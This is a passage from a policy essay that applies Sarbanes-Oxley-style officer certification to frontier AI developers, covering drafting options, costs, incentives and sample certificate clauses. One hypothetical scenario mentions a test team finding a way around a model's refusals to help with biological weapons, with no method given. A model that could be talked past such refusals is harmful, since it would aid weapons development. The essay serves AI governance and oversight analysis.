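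The SEC avoided this problem in 2002 by prescribing the wording of the certification and requiring officers with doubts to explain those doubts under oath. An AI law could do the same, with a space below the fixed text for exceptions. Each exception would have to identify the requirement, the version of the model and the date. Lawyers would spend their time on the exceptions, which are the part a regulator most wants to read. Some companies would try to claim vague exceptions to every requirement, so the regulator would need the power to reject a filing.

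### What the public would make of it

A certificate could persuade people that a model is safe when the officer has vouched only for the paperwork. Investors have had similar trouble with favorable opinions on internal controls. The Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) describes a study of companies that later restated their accounts. Auditors had given 34 percent of them adverse opinions on their controls during the misstated period or the year before. The other 66 percent had received favorable opinions, which their auditors revised only after the problem became public.

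The public could mistake a certificate for proof that a model is safe, but without one they would have to rely on the company's blog posts, which aren't obviously better. The risk comes mostly from how the certificate is presented. American share prospectuses carry a notice that the SEC has not approved the securities and that claiming otherwise is a crime. An AI certificate could carry a similar notice that the officer is vouching for certain procedures and that no official has found the model safe. The law could also ban companies from using the certificate in advertising and require them to publish the number of exceptions, even when the details are too sensitive to release.

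### Frameworks written to be easy to certify

The most serious objection for AI is that a developer can make its certificate true by promising less. It could replace "four sets of tests before any release" with "appropriate testing", and its chief executive could then sign without worry. State law would allow the change if the company published a justification.

Companies rearrange themselves to avoid this sort of duty. The SEC cites research on "bunching", in which unusually many companies stay just below the size at which stricter disclosure rules begin. One study of the years 1992 to 2018 found bunching at three thresholds, mostly because companies borrowed instead of selling shares. Another found that it had almost disappeared at the $75 million threshold after 2009. Rewriting a safety framework is much cheaper than changing how a company raises money, so AI developers would probably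 be more tempted to avoid the duty.

Publishing the frameworks offers some protection, because critics can compare the old version with the new one. Minimum standards would offer more, but someone would have to write them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California still has to make. Legislators can't simply borrow a standard from a neighboring field either. Model risk management is an established discipline for checking the models businesses rely on, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that its latest guidance excludes generative AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

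A simpler rule would not need an agreed standard. The officer would certify compliance with the framework in force when the model's training began, and list every requirement the company had removed or weakened since her last certificate. The company could still add tests, or replace a bad one if it explained why, but it couldn't avoid an inconvenient test by deleting it in the week before a launch.

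### What Sarbanes-Oxley costs

The GAO study, the latest official attempt to measure the cost of Sarbanes-Oxley, concentrates on section 404. Researchers can't observe the cost of the controls audit directly because auditors charge one fee for everything, so GAO looked at 98 companies that had grown too large to be exempt from that audit. In the year they lost the exemption, their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent. In a separate calculation that adjusted for revenue, companies subject to the audit paid 19 percent more than exempt ones. The sample was small, and GAO warns against applying its results to all public companies.

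Besides paying their auditors, companies with more than $10 billion in revenue spent an average of about $1.8 million on compliance, according to a 2023 Protiviti survey cited by GAO. Costs can also rise over time. One audit committee member told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing the company's controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while their fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's demands, but PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007.

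Small companies have had the strongest complaint about the cost of Sarbanes-Oxley. In 2006, Fox News reported earlier GAO figures showing that the smallest public companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents at the largest. Iliev's study of companies near the size cut-off also found a heavy burden. But exempting small companies may not remove every cost. Allen (2025) told a House subcommittee that financial regulation can have important indirect costs that don't depend on a company's size.

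Frontier developers are few and rich. Brookings estimates that SB 53's heavier duties apply to between five and eight companies. If each spent $1.8 million internally and $1 million on an outside audit of its release procedures, together they would pay between $14 million and $22 million a year. The first years would cost more, because most of the controls don't exist yet. Delaying a release could cost far more. If a new model brings in an extra $50 million a week, postponing it by one week to repeat a test costs almost 18 times the company's yearly compliance bill of $2.8 million.

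The SEC now wants to require fewer companies to pay for an audit of their controls. In 2011, its staff examined companies with $75 million to $250 million in publicly held shares and found no specific evidence that the savings from exempting them would justify the loss of investor protection (Claims Journal, 2011). In May 2026, the SEC proposed to exempt companies with less than $2 billion in publicly held shares, along with newer companies of any size. This would exempt about 1,600 companies, roughly 60 percent of those now subject to the audit. At the SEC's 2019 estimate of $210,000 per company, they would save about $335 million a year. The savings may be higher because the affected companies are larger than those behind the estimate. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that accounting firms could lose more than $400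 million.

The officers of those companies would still have to sign, but no auditor would check the controls behind their signatures. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form, calculates that about 81 percent of the domestic companies the SEC analyzed would go without the audit by default.

The evidence on what investors would lose is mixed. The SEC's 2011 study concluded that auditors' tests had generally revealed weaknesses that managers had not disclosed. A 2024 working paper examined companies that the SEC exempted in 2020 because they had little revenue, and found no decline in the quality of their controls or accounts. Fewer than 6 percent of exempt companies bought the audit voluntarily in 2024, so most evidently think it isn't worth the money. The SEC acknowledges that these companies may ignore benefits to people outside the company. In AI, nearly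 all the benefit of preventing a catastrophe would go to outsiders, so voluntary audits are likely to be too rare.

### Is caution a cost?

*Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking*, by Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, gives the best-known evidence that the Act made executives more timid. It is one of the comparisons with British and Canadian companies described earlier, and it found that after 2002 American companies invested less, held more cash and had steadier share prices. The changes were larger at big companies and at those that had spent heavily on research, and frontier developers fit both descriptions. The researchers concede that some other cause specific to the United States might explain the results, though they knew of none. Dey (2010), in a published discussion of the study titled *The chilling effect of Sarbanes-Oxley*, praised the care of the analysis but treated its conclusions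 with caution.

Studies comparing companies around the $75 million cut-off have reached different results. *SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation* (2019) found that companies subject to section 404 produced fewer patents than those that could postpone compliance, and that other inventors cited their patents less. The effect was stronger at companies short of money or likely to be sued. But Albuquerque and Zhu found no reduction in investment or other risk-taking, and neither study isolates the effect of the signature.

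If certification did make executives more cautious, shareholders in an ordinary company would have reason to complain. An investor who owns shares in a hundred companies wants each to take worthwhile risks, because gains at some offset losses at others. But an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who would never have shared in the profits.

Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $500 million but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, twice the profit. But if the company is worth $300 billion, that is the most its shareholders can lose, so their expected loss is only $300 million. On average, the release makes them better off and society as a whole worse off. An officer who was more cautious than her shareholders would like could therefore benefit the public.

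However, the certifying executive would be cautious about signing a false statement, not necessarily about causing a catastrophe. She could reduce the risk of a false statement by ordering fewer tests, or by cutting research that might reveal dangerous failures she would have to report. Bargeron and his colleagues counted lower research spending as a sign of caution, but some research at an AI company makes its models safer. Delaying a model also harms people if it would have helped doctors or defended hospitals against hackers. The extra caution is useful only if the easiest way for her to sign honestly is to run the tests and fix what they find.

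### The drafting choices

The table sets out three versions of the duty.

| Choice | Weak | Middling | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | Any officer the company picks | The chief executive | The chief executive and the head of safety |
| Claim | The company materially complied with its framework | The company ran every required test; unfixed failures are on a list | The same, under the framework in force when training began; the signers read every serious failure report |
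| Frequency | Once a year | Before each public release | Before each public release and before staff start using a model |
| Knowledge standard | Actual knowledge | Actual knowledge, after written questions to team leaders | Actual knowledge for a crime; carelessness for a civil penalty; honest belief after the required inquiries is a defense |
| Penalty | A fine on the company | The same, and prosecution of an officer who knowingly lies | The same, and a personal penalty and a year's bonus, which the company may not reimburse |
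| Option to admit non-compliance | None | A list of exceptions | A confidential list of exceptions, with lower penalties for faults the company reports itself |
| Sub-certifications | Optional | Signed answers from each team leader | Signed answers to set questions, renewed on the day of signing |
| Audit beneath the signature | None | Once a year | Once a year, including a comparison of test logs with failure reports |
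| Protection for whistleblowers | Existing law only | Employees who report a false certificate | The same for contractors, with a direct channel to the regulator |

New York's cybersecurity rule already gives companies the option to admit non-compliance. The lower penalties in the last column are meant to encourage companies to use such an option. The whistleblower row matters because SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to handle the most serious risks. An engineer who maintains the test logs might notice a false certificate but not be protected.

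*Frontier AI Auditing* describes the purpose of an audit as stopping companies from "grading their own homework". An auditor could do much of that without repeating every test, by comparing a sample of logged failures with the reports that reached the signers.

### Three clauses and one unread report

An officer's certificate under the weak version might consist of one sentence: "To the best of my knowledge, the company materially complied with its safety framework during the past year."

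The middle version would read: "I asked each test team's leader in writing whether the team had run every required test on this version of the model, and whether any failure remained unfixed. I have read their answers. To my knowledge, the company ran every required test and fixed every failure, except as I list below."

In the strong version, each signer would state: "Today I read every report in the company's register of serious test failures for this model. I have listed below each unfixed failure and the reason for going ahead. After making the inquiries the law requires, I believe the company ran every test required by the framework in force when training began, on this version of the model."

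Suppose a company's framework requires its model to refuse help with biological weapons and its engineers to fix any failure before release. On Monday, a test team finds a way around the refusals. The team leader files a report and emails a copy to the chief executive, who is busy with the launch and doesn't open it. On Thursday, an officer signs the certificate, and the company releases the model with the fault still in it.

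Under the weak clause, the company has picked its head of compliance to sign the annual certificate, which is due that day. He hasn't heard about the report. His statement is false, but he believes it, so he has done nothing wrong. The chief executive hasn't signed anything. If the fault is discovered, the state may fine the company for breaking its framework, as it already could under SB 53.

Under the middling clause, the chief executive has to sign. She sent her questions the previous Friday, and by the weekend every team leader had replied that there were no unfixed failures. She read the replies. Her statement that the company fixed every failure is wrong, but she made it "to my knowledge", and she doesn't know the contents of an email she hasn't opened. A prosecutor could allege deliberate ignorance but would have to show that she suspected something. If she had never sent the questions,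 or never read the answers, her statement that she had done both would be knowingly false, and prosecutors could charge her even if she didn't know that the model was faulty.

Under the strong clause, she has to state that she read every report in the register that day. She knows she hasn't, and if she signs anyway, the prosecutor can show that her statement was false from the computer log, which records who opened each report. It is far more likely that she reads the report on Thursday morning because she doesn't want to commit a crime. She can then postpone the launch, or release the model anyway and list the failure, thereby telling the regulator in writing that her company is breaking its own framework.

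Even under the strong clause, the chief executive can sign honestly if the team leader never files the report, and only the auditor or a whistleblower is likely to expose the fault. The chief executive also needs a manageable number of reports. If a company runs 2,000 tests before a release and the model fails 5 percent of them, she has 100 reports to read, which takes almost 17 hours at ten minutes each. If she reads only the serious ones and there are ten, she can finish in under two hours. But someone has to decide which failures are serious, and that person will be under the same pressure as an accountant deciding whether a weakness is material. The law could settle most cases by treating as serious any failure that the framework requires the company to fix before release.

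Legislators who found the strong clause too harsh could improve the middling one by requiring team leaders to confirm their answers on the day the chief executive signs. The team leader who replied "no unfixed failures" on Saturday would then have had to change his answer on Thursday, the day of signing.
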